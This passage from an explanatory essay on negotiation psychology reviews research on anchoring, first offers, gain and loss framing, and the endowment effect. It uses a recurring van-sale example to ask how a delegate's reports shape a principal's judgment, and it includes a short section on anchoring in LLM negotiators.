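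This may help explain why the tent peaks at equality while the coin buyers in Study 4 were least satisfied with an equal split. The coin seller was a stranger. More importantly, the seller's surplus was money the buyer could have kept by bargaining harder. In the dispute ratings, the other party's payoff could rise while one's own stayed the same, so a larger payoff for them didn't necessarily mean that one could have got more. A van owner selling once to a stranger is closer to the coin buyer, whereas a firm negotiating with a supplier it likes and depends on may be closer to the people who rated the disputes.

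Beranek and colleagues also had participants play games for money, including one in which a player proposed how to split a sum and another could reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Participants whose ratings showed the strongest dislike of having less than someone else were only slightly more likely to reject low offers. Principals may likewise resent the buyer's large gain and still endorse the sale.

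The tent-shaped pattern also appears in some comparisons with other people. In *Social Utility, Inequality Aversion, and Rank-Status*, Cavve, Hurlstone and Farrell had 209 people rate pairs of outcomes, such as their own income and a co-worker's. Average satisfaction peaked when the two were equal, and being ahead usually reduced it about as much as being behind. The coin buyers, however, were happier when their friend had done worse. Perhaps people take credit for a low price they bargained for, which they can't do with an income a researcher assigned them. Cavve and colleagues' participants also saw all the income pairs on one screen, while each coin buyer saw only one version, and seeing the pairs together may have made participants think about fairness.

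### When a comparable sale is evidence

The neighbour's $9,500 is also evidence about the market, so an owner who becomes less satisfied after hearing it may have learned that $9,000 was a poor price. Becoming less satisfied for that reason is rational, and a principal who ignored comparable sales would be easy to exploit.

The owner learns something from hearing the price if it changes a belief about the facts, such as the typical price of a van like this or the most that a buyer would pay. If those beliefs stay the same but the owner's rating of the deal changes, the comparison has only reframed the deal.

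Suppose the owner's reference point is a guess that similar vans sell for $9,000 on average, so the $9,000 sale rates 0. If the owner trusts this guess no more than a single sale, the neighbour's price should move it halfway, to $9,250. With λ at 2, the rating should then fall to −500. If the owner has instead seen 24 comparable sales averaging $9,000, the neighbour's sale raises that average to only $9,020, and the rating should fall to −40. A fall to −1,000 would mean that the neighbour's price has replaced the average as the reference point.

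An owner can learn something about the market from a randomly chosen sale, but may learn very little from one that somebody picked for its price, as with the pair who announced $5,500 in Study 1. Novemsky and Schweitzer point out that a car salesperson can choose from many past deals to give a buyer a flattering external comparison. The buyer learns that at least one person paid more, which is true of nearly every deal.

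People can also react differently to the same price for reasons unrelated to the market. In *Social preferences shaped by conflicting motives*, Choshen-Hillel and Yaniv (2012) asked 100 students to imagine that they had bought a camera for 1,500 shekels and that someone else bought the same model two months later. The students rated whether they would rather hear that this person had paid 1,500 or 1,200, on a scale from 1 (prefer 1,500) to 6 (prefer 1,200). The average was 2.39 among those who imagined having no part in the second purchase and 3.80 among those who imagined having sent the buyer to the shop. Both groups would learn the same thing about the camera market from a price of 1,200. The question was about the other buyer's price, so it doesn't directly measure the students' satisfaction with their own purchase.

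### Does the effect survive knowing the market?

One way to separate learning from reframing is to test whether a comparison still matters when the principal already knows the market. Novemsky and Schweitzer's Study 5 comes close to this test. They gave 202 airport passengers the coin story, in which a friend had paid either more or less. In some passengers' versions, an expert then valued the coin at $120 or $45.

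Without an appraisal, satisfaction was 5.94 when the friend had paid more and 3.31 when the friend had paid less, a gap of 2.63. An appraisal of $120 reduced the gap to 1.61, and an appraisal of $45 reduced it to 0.41, too small to distinguish from chance. At least part of the effect therefore seems to come from not knowing what the coin is worth.

The remaining 1.61 points may not all be due to framing, because a buyer can learn things from a friend's price that aren't in an appraisal. Someone who knows that the coin is worth $120 can still learn from a friend's $60 price that sellers at the show accept much less than $80. Study 3 has a similar weakness. Its effects remained after Novemsky and Schweitzer controlled statistically for what people thought the coin was worth, but they measured this with a single dollar estimate, and people can learn about more than the coin's value from a friend's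 price.

A better test would show principals the whole distribution of prices. Every owner could see the same list of 25 sales of equally good vans, including one by a neighbour at $9,500 and one by another neighbour at $8,500. After their own vans sold for $9,000, half of the owners would get a reminder of the $9,500 sale and half a reminder of the $8,500 sale. Since both sales were already on the list, neither reminder would add information about the market, and a difference in ratings between the groups would point to framing.

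All the owners in this test know how $9,000 ranks among the 25 sales, so a stable wish to do better than other sellers would affect both groups equally, unless the owners cared about one neighbour in particular. This matters because Novemsky and Schweitzer conclude that negotiators like to outperform others for its own sake, and an owner who does isn't mistaken to mind the neighbour's higher price.

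After the reminder, the owners should also estimate the typical price of a van. If the group reminded of $9,500 gives higher estimates, the neighbour's price may be lowering their ratings by acting as an anchor rather than as a reference point.

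## How opening offers and other anchors shift judgment

Psychologists call an anchor's effect assimilation because the later estimate or offer moves towards the anchor. A reference point works by contrast, making an outcome look better or worse than it would on its own. The van's advertised price of $12,000 can have both effects on the owner. If it raises the owner's estimate of the van's worth from $9,000 to $10,000, a $9,000 sale looks poor by comparison, even if the owner never thinks about the advertisement again.

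The same advertisement also raises the buyer's estimate of the van's value, which makes a higher price acceptable, but $9,000 still looks like a bargain next to the advertised $12,000. A high asking price can therefore raise the sale price while making the seller less satisfied with the deal and the buyer more satisfied.

An anchor can shift people's judgment even when they can see that it is meaningless. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The typical answer was 25 percent after the wheel showed 10, and 45 percent after it showed 65. A 55-point difference between the anchors therefore produced a 20-point difference between the typical answers.

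### Three proposed mechanisms

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor and move away from it only until they reach a plausible value. An owner who finds anything between $8,000 and $10,000 plausible would stop at $10,000 when adjusting down from $12,000, but at $8,000 when adjusting up from $6,000.

Another explanation, selective accessibility, is that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. When Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave people a high price for a car, luxury features, reliability and low mileage came to mind more easily. The van owner wondering whether $12,000 is right may likewise think of the new tyres and forget the rust.

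In scale distortion, which Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012, an anchor changes how people use numbers without changing their beliefs about what they are judging. People who have just estimated a dog's weight give a lower figure for a giraffe's, though presumably they don't think the giraffe is any smaller. If the asking price works this way, the owner who says "$10,000" may think no more highly of the van than before. A reminder about the rust would then do little to correct the figure, and the figure would be a poor guide to how much the van matters to the owner.

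None of these explanations is secure. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if people adjust step by step from an anchor, hurrying them should leave their estimates closer to it. Four preregistered studies with 898 participants found no such effect. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was double or half the true figure. Estimates were 1,567 kilometres longer on average after high anchors than after low ones, but a two-minute limit on the task made no significant difference.

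However, that limit may not have hurried anyone. Most people under it completed only 12 to 17 of the 30 rivers, so they spent about as long on each river as people without a limit. Two of the other studies limited the time for each question but used unusual tasks in which anchoring was weak or absent. The remaining study is therefore the best evidence against the model, because it limited the time per question and found ordinary anchoring but no effect of time. Röseler and colleagues also think earlier experiments have already falsified selective accessibility, although they still expect some kind of adjustment model to succeed.

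### The advantage of opening, and how to cancel it

In all three experiments in Galinsky and Mussweiler's *First offers as anchors* (2001), whichever side made the first offer got the better price, and first offers strongly predicted the final price. According to Oesch and Galinsky, this advantage disappeared when the recipient thought about their own target, the opponent's alternatives or the opponent's walk-away price, but not when they thought about their own best alternative or the opponent's target.

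Suppose a buyer opens at $7,500 for the van. The owner can resist that number by thinking of the $11,000 target or of the $9,800 the buyer would pay if pressed. Thinking of the dealer's $8,000 offer does not help, even though it is the right standard for deciding whether to accept a deal. Galinsky and Mussweiler attributed this to selective accessibility, meaning that the helpful thoughts contradict the idea that the van is worth little. But the helpful thoughts also involve higher numbers than the unhelpful ones, so the owner may be supplying a second anchor. The finding could therefore be correct even if selective accessibility is wrong.

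How well a first offer works as an anchor also depends on how extreme it is and how it is worded. Oesch and Galinsky report that the best openings were outside the range where a deal was possible, but not so far outside that the recipient dismissed them. In the five experiments of *Open to offers, but resisting requests*, the usual advantage of going first appeared when the opening was worded as an offer, but disappeared or even reversed when it was worded as a request. A request draws attention to what the other side must give up. None of the three mechanisms above obviously predicts this difference, since the number is the same either way.

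Kristensen and Gärling's experiments separate a first offer's effect as an anchor from its comparison with a reference point. Suppose two buyers receive the same opening offer of $12,000 for a van, but one believes such vans sell for $13,000 and the other believes $11,000. The anchor is the same, but the offer is a gain to the first buyer and a loss to the second. Buyers in the experiments paid more when they saw the first offer as a gain, so the buyer who believes $13,000 should end up paying more. *Beyond the First Offer* (Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting, 2023) reports that Kristensen and Gärling later found that a seller's first offer also changed the buyer's own walk-away price. Even irrelevant figures, such as a price an employee had stated by mistake, have worked as anchors.

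A higher opening offer from a seller pulls the buyer's estimate up, but it is also more likely to exceed the buyer's reference point and make the buyer resist. This may be one reason why more extreme opening offers eventually stop improving the outcome for the side that makes them.

### Offer and counteroffer together

Most research on first offers ignores the counteroffer. Lipp and colleagues studied both in an online experiment in which 103 pairs negotiated the price of a pharmaceutical plant by exchanging only numbers. The seller could instead get €17 million by selling the plant for parts, and the buyer could build a new one for €25 million. The researchers assigned the opening offer, and the other side chose its counteroffer freely.

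| Who opened | Opening offer | Average counteroffer | Midpoint | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | €31m | €20.8m | €25.9m | €25.3m |
| Seller | €27m | €20.7m | €23.9m | €24.4m |
| Seller | €23m | €19.8m | €21.4m | €21.4m |
| Buyer | €19m | €25.8m | €22.4m | €22.5m |
| Buyer | €15m | €25.3m | €20.2m | €21.6m |
| Buyer | €11m | €25.9m | €18.5m | €20.3m |

The average price for the same plant differed by €5 million between the top and bottom rows of the table. Buyers who faced the €31 million opening agreed to pay slightly more, on average, than a new plant would have cost them. But making a mild opening offer gave no advantage. Sellers who opened at €23 million got €1.1 million less than sellers who let the buyer open at €19 million. Aggressive openings also did not produce significantly better prices than medium ones. The table leaves out pairs who failed to agree, and failures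 seemed to be more common after aggressive openings.

The buyer's counteroffer also affected the price. Each extra €1 million in the counteroffer was associated with a price about €0.76 million higher after a mild opening by the seller, but only €0.35 million higher after an aggressive one.

In four of the six rows, the price is within about €0.6 million of the midpoint between the two offers. This suggests a simpler explanation than anchored beliefs. If both sides concede at a similar pace, or think it fair to split the difference, the opening offers will determine the price even if neither side changes its mind about what the plant is worth. So a strong link between opening offers and final prices is weak evidence that anyone's judgment has shifted.

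Counteroffers also affect satisfaction. In a separate study, 190 people made a first offer to buy or sell a car and received an automatic counteroffer 5, 20 or 50 percent away from it. On a seven-point scale, buyers' satisfaction with the negotiation so far was 5.3, 4.3 and 2.6 respectively, and sellers' was 5.6, 3.9 and 2.1. Their next offers changed much less. With first offers held constant, the most extreme counteroffer raised buyers' next offers by about $580 and lowered sellers' by about $370 compared with the mildest. Buyers were offering, and sellers asking, between $6,000 and $7,500 for the car.

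Some of this dissatisfaction seems to last until the deal is done. Among the pairs who negotiated over the plant, a €10 million wider gap between the opening offers went with ratings about half a point lower on a five-point scale, for both sides, after adjusting for final price and role. The unadjusted group averages do not differ reliably. If the effect is real, two people can get the same terms and rate them differently because one had to bargain across a wider gap. A principal who sends a delegate avoids that experience, unless the delegate reports how far apart the two sides began.

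### Arbitrary numbers and orderly values

All of these anchors came from people with an interest in the deal, so they might carry some information. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec removed that possibility in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 MBA students six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

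Students whose digits were in the top fifth were willing to pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Each group had only about 11 people, but the correlation between digits and stated values was significant for all six products. More than 95 percent of the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one, so they seemed to know which product in each pair they preferred, but not what either was worth to them in dollars.

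To rule out the possibility that the students were just unsure how much they would enjoy the products, Ariely and colleagues played people an unpleasant noise through headphones and then asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. In one experiment with 132 people, those who first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, those who first considered 50 cents asked for 60, and those who saw no price asked for 44. All three groups raised their prices in similar proportions for longer noises. The groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of pricing and hearing the noise.

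Competitive bidding did not remove the anchor's effect either. When people competed to be paid for listening to sounds, their bids converged within each group but not between groups with different anchors. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups.

The earliest anchor mattered most. In another experiment, people considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order, for listening to three different noises. For the last noise, those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although they had just considered 90, while those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63. Ariely and colleagues concluded that an initial valuation is largely arbitrary, but that people keep later valuations consistent with it. They call this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

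A principal's valuations can be consistent with one another and still depend on an anchor, which makes the principal's true verdict hard to identify. Suppose an owner wants $10,000 for a van, more for one with lower mileage and less for one with a dent. These preferences seem firm because they are consistent, but the same pattern could have formed around $8,000 if the owner had seen a different number first.

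The anchors shifted prices but did not detectably change how annoying people found the noise compared with other irritations. On average, people ranked it between just missing a bus and discovering they had bought spoiled milk. Rankings therefore seem steadier than prices. The van sale likewise ranks above the dealer's offer against any fixed reference point, and a principal choosing between two offers of money can rely on that ranking. But if there were no dealer and the owner's alternative was to keep the van, the walk-away price would be the amount the owner needed to be paid to give it up, and these experiments shifted that kind of value.

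### What replications found

*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the test and found only very weak anchoring with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. An earlier Swedish replication by Bergman and colleagues found the effect for five of six products. A later study also reported failing to replicate one of the noise experiments, but Uri, Joe and Leif argued that its results were entirely consistent with the original in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a 2013 post on their blog Data Colada.

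Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to explain the disagreement. They ran the product experiment with 392 students, varying whether the anchor was a Social Security number or a random one and whether the setting was a class or a laboratory. Anchoring appeared throughout, and its strength was near the middle of the earlier results. These differences in procedure did not explain why others had found stronger or weaker effects. The effect did depend on whether the anchors fell within the range of prices people would plausibly pay.

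Maniadis, who co-wrote the 2012 replication, later pooled 53 valuation studies with other colleagues and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported, so threefold differences like those for the keyboard are probably not typical. The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes from estimates of all kinds. Answers given after high and low anchors differed by 0.825 standard deviations on average, which is a large effect, but it was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number.

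A buyer's opening offer is some evidence of what buyers will pay, so a sensible person should give it some weight. The anchors with the strongest effects are often of this kind. Experiments that use random digits as anchors show that anchoring can be an error, but they probably understate how far a real offer moves people. With a real offer, it is hard to tell how much of the movement is a mistake.

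### Anchored AI negotiators

Language models also tend to settle near the opening offer. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had copies of the same model bargain with each other in 100 games, with the seller's costs between 20 and 40 units and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. The correlation between the opening offer and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers with quite different costs often opened at the same round number, such as 50.

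Those openings weren't randomly assigned, so whatever led a model to open high may also have led it to hold out for more. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of cause and effect in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* They ran 322 simulated sales under each set of instructions, and under some sets they told the seller to open above its target. On a scale where 0 is the seller's assumed minimum price and 1 is its target, this instruction raised GPT-4o's average result from 0.61 to 0.98. Warning the buyer about the tactic lowered the average only to 0.92. Models trained to reason at length before answering were less susceptible to the tactic as buyers.

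*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a similar effect. A camera generally sold for more when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and for less when the buyer made the first offer. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones used in these experiments and may be harder to anchor.

As with the pharmaceutical plant, the final price can follow the opening offer without any change in what the negotiators think the item is worth. A shift in the delegate's own estimate is more worrying for a principal. Suppose a buyer opens at $7,500 and the delegate's estimate of the van's market value falls from $9,000 to $8,500, a third of the way towards the offer. The delegate sells for $9,000 and honestly reports a price $500 above market value. The owner sees a gain that exists only because the buyer opened low. The owner could prevent this by asking for the delegate's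 estimate before any offers arrive.

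## Describing the same terms as a gain or a loss

A delegate can also influence the principal by describing the same terms either as a gain, something the principal receives, or as a loss, something the principal gives up. This doesn't require a comparison figure or an anchor. For example, a supplier's promise to deliver 95 percent of orders on time also means that 5 percent may arrive late. A firm may prefer the first description, although both describe the same contract.

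Wording matters especially when the principal has to choose between a certain deal and a risky alternative, because people tend to avoid risk when they see outcomes as gains and take risks when they see them as losses. Negotiators often face this choice, since accepting an offer gives a known result, while holding out may lead to something better or worse.

### Sell now or wait

Suppose the van's owner has an offer of $9,000 but could wait for another buyer. There is an even chance that this buyer will pay $10,000. Otherwise, the owner will have to take the dealer's $8,000. Waiting is therefore worth $9,000 on average, the same as selling now.

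The owner will get at least $8,000 either way, so only $2,000 is at stake. The delegate can say that selling now secures $1,000 of it, while waiting gives an even chance of getting all $2,000 or nothing. The delegate could just as accurately say that selling now gives up $1,000, while waiting gives an even chance of giving up nothing or all $2,000. The first description encourages the owner to judge both options against $8,000, and the second against $10,000.

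With the straight-line value function from the first section, the two options tie under either description. Tversky and Kahneman's curved 1992 version breaks the tie because it values a gain of y dollars at y^0.88 and a loss of y dollars at −2.25 × y^0.88. The table uses the stated probabilities without weighting them, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Judged from | Selling now | Waiting | Better option |
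|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 1,000^0.88 ≈ 436 | ½ × 2,000^0.88 ≈ 402 | Sell |
| $10,000 | −2.25 × 1,000^0.88 ≈ −982 | ½ × −2.25 × 2,000^0.88 ≈ −904 | Wait |

The preference reverses because the second $1,000 counts for less than the first. An even chance of gaining $2,000 is therefore worth less than a certain $1,000, and an even chance of losing $2,000 hurts less than a certain loss of $1,000. Loss aversion does not cause the reversal, because λ = 2.25 multiplies both values in the bottom row, and the owner would still wait if λ were 1.

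The margin is small, though. With these numbers, an owner who judges from $8,000 would take any certain price above about $8,910 rather than wait, while one who judges from $10,000 would need about $9,090. The wording should change the decision only if the offer falls within that $180 range. Prospect theory also assumes that people give an even chance less than half the weight of a certainty. That makes waiting less attractive when the owner sees the outcomes as gains and more attractive when the owner sees them as losses, so the true range is probably wider.

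The best-known evidence for this reversal comes from a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. According to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, 72 percent of participants chose the certain programme. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first, and 78 percent of them chose the gamble. Support for the certain programme fell from 72 to 22 percent, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently under the other wording.

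The wording did not decide everyone's answer. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, points out that prospect theory, taken literally, predicts that all participants will choose the safe option in the gain version and gamble in the loss version. About a quarter of participants in each version did the opposite.

### Bargaining and lawsuits

In 1985, Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman tested framing in a simulated labour negotiation. Negotiators whose instructions presented the possible results as gains made more concessions and did better overall than those whose instructions presented them as losses. Holding out is the riskier choice in such talks, because it may win a better settlement or end in a breakdown.

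In another experiment from that year, Bazerman, Thomas Magliozzi and Neale showed some buyers and sellers the net profit they would make from each possible agreement, and showed others the expenses that each agreement would subtract from a fixed gross profit. The payoffs were identical, but the people who saw profits completed more deals. Completing more deals does not always mean getting better ones, and a principal with a strong alternative might prefer a delegate who is slower to concede.

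Lawsuits are useful for this kind of research because litigants choose between a certain settlement and an uncertain trial. Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), in *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, asked undergraduates to imagine that they were plaintiffs with a settlement offer. In three experiments, the students found the offer more attractive when the scenario made it look like a gain than when an economically equivalent scenario made it look like a loss.

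Jeffrey Rachlinski compared law students playing plaintiffs with law students playing defendants. The plaintiffs could accept a $200,000 settlement or take an even chance of winning $400,000 at trial. The defendants could pay $200,000 to settle or take an even chance of having to pay $400,000 at trial. Seventy-seven percent of the plaintiffs preferred to settle, compared with 31 percent of the defendants.

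But Rachlinski changed the outcome as well as the wording, because plaintiffs would receive $200,000 and defendants would pay it. Gilliland and Dunn (2008), in *Decision making in civil disputes*, separated the effect of legal role from that of framing by testing each role under each frame. Both plaintiffs and defendants were more willing to settle under the positive frame, and a second experiment gave the same result.

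People can prefer a gamble to a sure gain when the chance of winning is very small. Guthrie gave law students a case in which the plaintiff had a 1 percent chance of winning $5,000 and could settle for $50. Sixty-two percent of the plaintiffs preferred to go to trial, while 84 percent of the defendants preferred to settle. According to prospect theory, this happens because people give extra weight to small probabilities. An owner with a tiny chance of finding a collector who would pay a fortune for the van might therefore hold out, even if the delegate describes the choice only in terms of gains.

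### Are experts less susceptible?

In *Psychology, Economics, and Settlement* (1997), Korobkin and Guthrie found that lawyers came closer than lay people to comparing a settlement with the expected financial value of a trial. Framing and anchoring influenced the lawyers much less than they influenced students in the role of litigants. If framing affects experts less than other people, a principal might do well to rely on an expert delegate's judgment.

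Belton, Thomson and Dhami (2014), in *Lawyer and Nonlawyer Susceptibility to Framing Effects in Out‐of‐Court Civil Litigation Settlement*, compared lawyers with other professionals. Both groups were much more likely to settle in the gain version of a dispute than in the loss version. The lawyers were more likely to consider the case's expected value, but the evidence that framing influenced them less than it influenced the others was weaker than in earlier studies.

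Framing also affects judges. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 163 federal magistrate judges about a copyright case in which the plaintiff had an even chance of winning $200,000 and a trial would cost each side $50,000. On average, the plaintiff could therefore expect to gain $50,000 from a trial and the defendant could expect to lose $150,000. The judges considered either a $60,000 offer to the plaintiff or a demand that the defendant pay $140,000, so settling was $10,000 better on average than a trial for either side. Among judges who took the plaintiff's perspective, 40 percent favoured settling, compared with 25 percent of those who took the defendant's. Among practising lawyers who considered a nearly identical case, the figures were 44 and 24 percent.

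These gaps of 15 and 20 points are much smaller than the 46-point gap among Rachlinski's law students, although the students' case involved different sums and no legal costs. Most of the judges and lawyers on both sides of the case rejected the better option, the settlement, so framing can't be the only reason they did so.

An adviser who is less susceptible to framing doesn't always improve the principal's decision. Korobkin and Guthrie conclude that lawyers make settlement more efficient when their clients are making a cognitive error, but not when the clients have different preferences or goals. An owner who rejects $9,000 only because the delegate called it a loss would benefit from more detached advice, but one who needs $10,000 to pay off a loan has a reason to gamble however the delegate describes the sale. Even a delegate who resists framing can pass a frame on to the principal, who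 has only the delegate's description to go by.

### Offers and requests

Wording can matter even when neither option is risky. The opening proposals in the previous section, for example, worked better as offers than as requests. A buyer can offer $9,000 for the owner's van or request the van in return for $9,000.

In *Open to offers, but resisting requests*, Majer, Trötschel and colleagues compared the two wordings. They expected a request to make the other side resist the proposal out of what they call concession aversion, a reluctance to give something up. Concession aversion resembles loss aversion, because it depends on giving more weight to what one gives up than to what one gets. The curve that reversed the choice in the van table can't explain it, because there is no gamble.

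A delegate who relays a buyer's message can reword a request as an offer without changing the price. But the experiments tested people who were still bargaining. A principal who reads about the proposal in a report might react less strongly, because the delegate, not the principal, has to answer the buyer.

### How well the effects hold up

Researchers have reproduced the disease problem's pattern in hundreds of studies. A 2018 meta-analysis by Steiger and Kühberger found that variations in the task, such as its subject matter or how people answered, usually changed the size of the effect without removing it.

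The evidence is less complete for descriptions of a single feature, such as the supplier's 95 percent. Kühberger considers the framing effect robust for such descriptions but knows of no meta-analysis of it. The effect shrinks or disappears when people can try a product as well as read about it. A delegate's wording of the delivery record may therefore have little influence on a firm that has bought from the supplier for years.

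A delegate might also urge the principal to sign by saying either that signing will secure a discount or that not signing will lose it. Meta-analyses of this kind of message have found very small and mostly insignificant effects, so the choice of wording seems unlikely to make much difference to endorsement.

Even in the disease problem, the effect depends heavily on what the description leaves out. The first version says that 200 people will be saved but omits the other 400, while it gives both possible results of the gamble. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) predicts the consequences of such omissions with a simple scoring rule from earlier work with Dou. A description scores +1 if it mentions only the good side of an option, −1 if it mentions only the bad side and 0 if it mentions both. The predicted preference for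 the gamble is the risky option's score minus the certain option's score. The predicted framing effect is half the difference between that preference under loss wording and under gain wording.

In the original problem, the preference for the gamble is 0 − 1 = −1 with gain wording and 0 − (−1) = +1 with loss wording, so the predicted effect is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1. The table applies the rule to the van, and its last column gives the usual results from experiments with problems like the disease one.

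| Gain wording | Loss wording | Predicted effect | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell and get $1,000, or wait for an even chance of getting $2,000 or nothing | Sell and give up $1,000, or wait for an even chance of giving up nothing or $2,000 | +1 | Standard effect |
| Sell and get $1,000, or wait with an even chance of getting nothing | Sell and give up $1,000, or wait with an even chance of giving up nothing | +2 | Larger effect |
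| Sell and get $1,000, or wait for an even chance of getting $2,000 | Sell and give up $1,000, or wait with an even chance of giving up $2,000 | 0 | No effect |
| Sell and do not get $1,000, or wait for an even chance of getting $2,000 or nothing | Sell and do not give up $1,000, or wait for an even chance of giving up nothing or $2,000 | −1 | Reversed effect |
| Sell and get $1,000 but not the other $1,000, or wait for an even chance of getting $2,000 or nothing | Sell and give up $1,000 but not the other $1,000, or wait for an even chance of giving up nothing or $2,000 | 0 | No effect in most earlier studies |

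The explanation based on reference points does not easily account for this pattern. Prospect theory has no rule for what people infer about an outcome that a description omits. If the framing effect arose only because words like "saved" and "die" set the reference point, filling in the missing half of the description shouldn't change it so much. One alternative explanation is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain option is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second. An owner is less likely to read an exact price of $9,000 as a minimum.

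The words do seem to have some effect of their own. In DeKay and Dou's experiment with 1,427 people, the scoring rule predicted choices well, but a framing effect remained even when the descriptions were complete. Only 97 people had seen the complete descriptions, so DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 Americans and planned for 480 to see them. The new study also varied which option came first. One of its four scenarios was an investment with $15,000 at risk, which is closer to a negotiated deal than a disease scenario is. Framing effects again persisted with complete descriptions.

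A complete description can still use only gain wording or only loss wording. Participants in DeKay's gain condition read how many would be saved and how many would not, while those in the loss condition read how many would die and how many would not. Kühberger also discusses a 2001 study by James Druckman in which showing people both wordings removed the effect. The two results are compatible and together suggest that the owner needs to hear that selling now both gets $1,000 and gives up $1,000, and to hear waiting described both ways too.

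Selling and waiting are worth the same on average, so even after hearing both wordings, a cautious owner can reasonably sell and a bolder one can reasonably wait. Selling under one wording and waiting under the other is harder to defend, because it violates description invariance, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on their description.

### What a speaker's wording reveals

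A change of preference is easier to defend if the listener can learn something from the wording. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the cup used to be full, even though "half full" describes the same amount of water.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that responding differently to two descriptions is irrational only if the descriptions are information equivalent, meaning that listeners can infer nothing relevant to their choice from which one the speaker used. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of ground beef, which people rate more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. But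 calling the beef 75% lean may also imply that most ground beef is less lean, which would be a good reason to prefer it.

The owner can make a similar inference about the van. A delegate who says that selling now gives up $1,000 seems to regard $10,000 as the normal price, while one who says that it secures $1,000 seems to regard $8,000 as normal. If the delegate knows the market, the owner might take the loss wording as a hint that the chance of a $10,000 sale is 60 percent rather than 50. Waiting would then be sensible, because it would be worth $9,200 on average, compared with $9,000 from selling now.

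How much the owner should infer from the wording depends on why the delegate chose it. A delegate who earns a fee only if the van sells has a reason to use gain wording whatever the market is like. In experiments, researchers usually assign the wording at random, so participants can't learn from it what the researchers think is normal. But participants generally don't know this, so it is not obviously a mistake for them to interpret the wording as they would in conversation.

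Leakage explains the beef example more convincingly than the van example. People who read about the beef don't know how lean ground beef usually is, whereas the owner already knows the possible prices and has an estimate of the odds. The wording can improve the owner's decision only if it reveals that the delegate doubts this estimate, and the owner could find that out more reliably by asking. If the delegate confirms that the chance is even and the owner's choice still depends on the wording, leakage about the odds can't explain the effect.

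## Ownership, provisional terms and expected terms

The order in which a delegate reports terms can also make part of a deal feel like a loss. If the van's owner hears on Monday that a buyer will pay at once, immediate payment may feel settled by Wednesday. Giving it up for a higher price may then feel like a loss, even though the owner has not signed or received anything.

Research on this kind of attachment began with things people own. In 1980, the economist Richard Thaler gave the name "endowment effect" to people's frequent tendency to ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it.

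### The mug experiments

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to every other student in a Cornell class of 44. The mugs cost $6 at the university bookstore. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students the prices at which they would buy. Owners had no reason to like the mugs more than the other students did, so about 11 mugs should have changed hands in each round. Over four rounds, the number of trades ranged from one to four. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that.

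The same students had just traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, and the number of trades was almost exactly what theory predicted, so they evidently understood how the market worked. In a later experiment with 59 people, the experimenters drew the price at random, so nobody could gain by misstating what a mug was worth to them. The median value was $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

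Another experiment added a group of choosers, who could take either a mug or a sum of money. Sellers faced the same decision, since they would also go home with one or the other. But the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the median buyer's $2.87. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore seems to come from reluctance to give up the mug, and little from reluctance to spend money. Gal's inertia could also produce this result, since sellers could keep what they had by doing nothing and choosers could not.

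Kahneman and colleagues expected no endowment effect for goods held for resale, such as a shopkeeper's stock, or for items the owner could replace for less than the sale price. An owner who drives the van every day resembles the mug owners more than a dealer with 20 vans does.

### Procedure and experience

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that the gap came from participants misunderstanding how experimenters elicit prices. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), they combined precautions that earlier researchers had used separately, including anonymity, practice and training, and found no significant gap between buying and selling prices for mugs. In a 2011 reply to critics, they reported that they could make the gap for such goods appear or disappear by changing the procedure.

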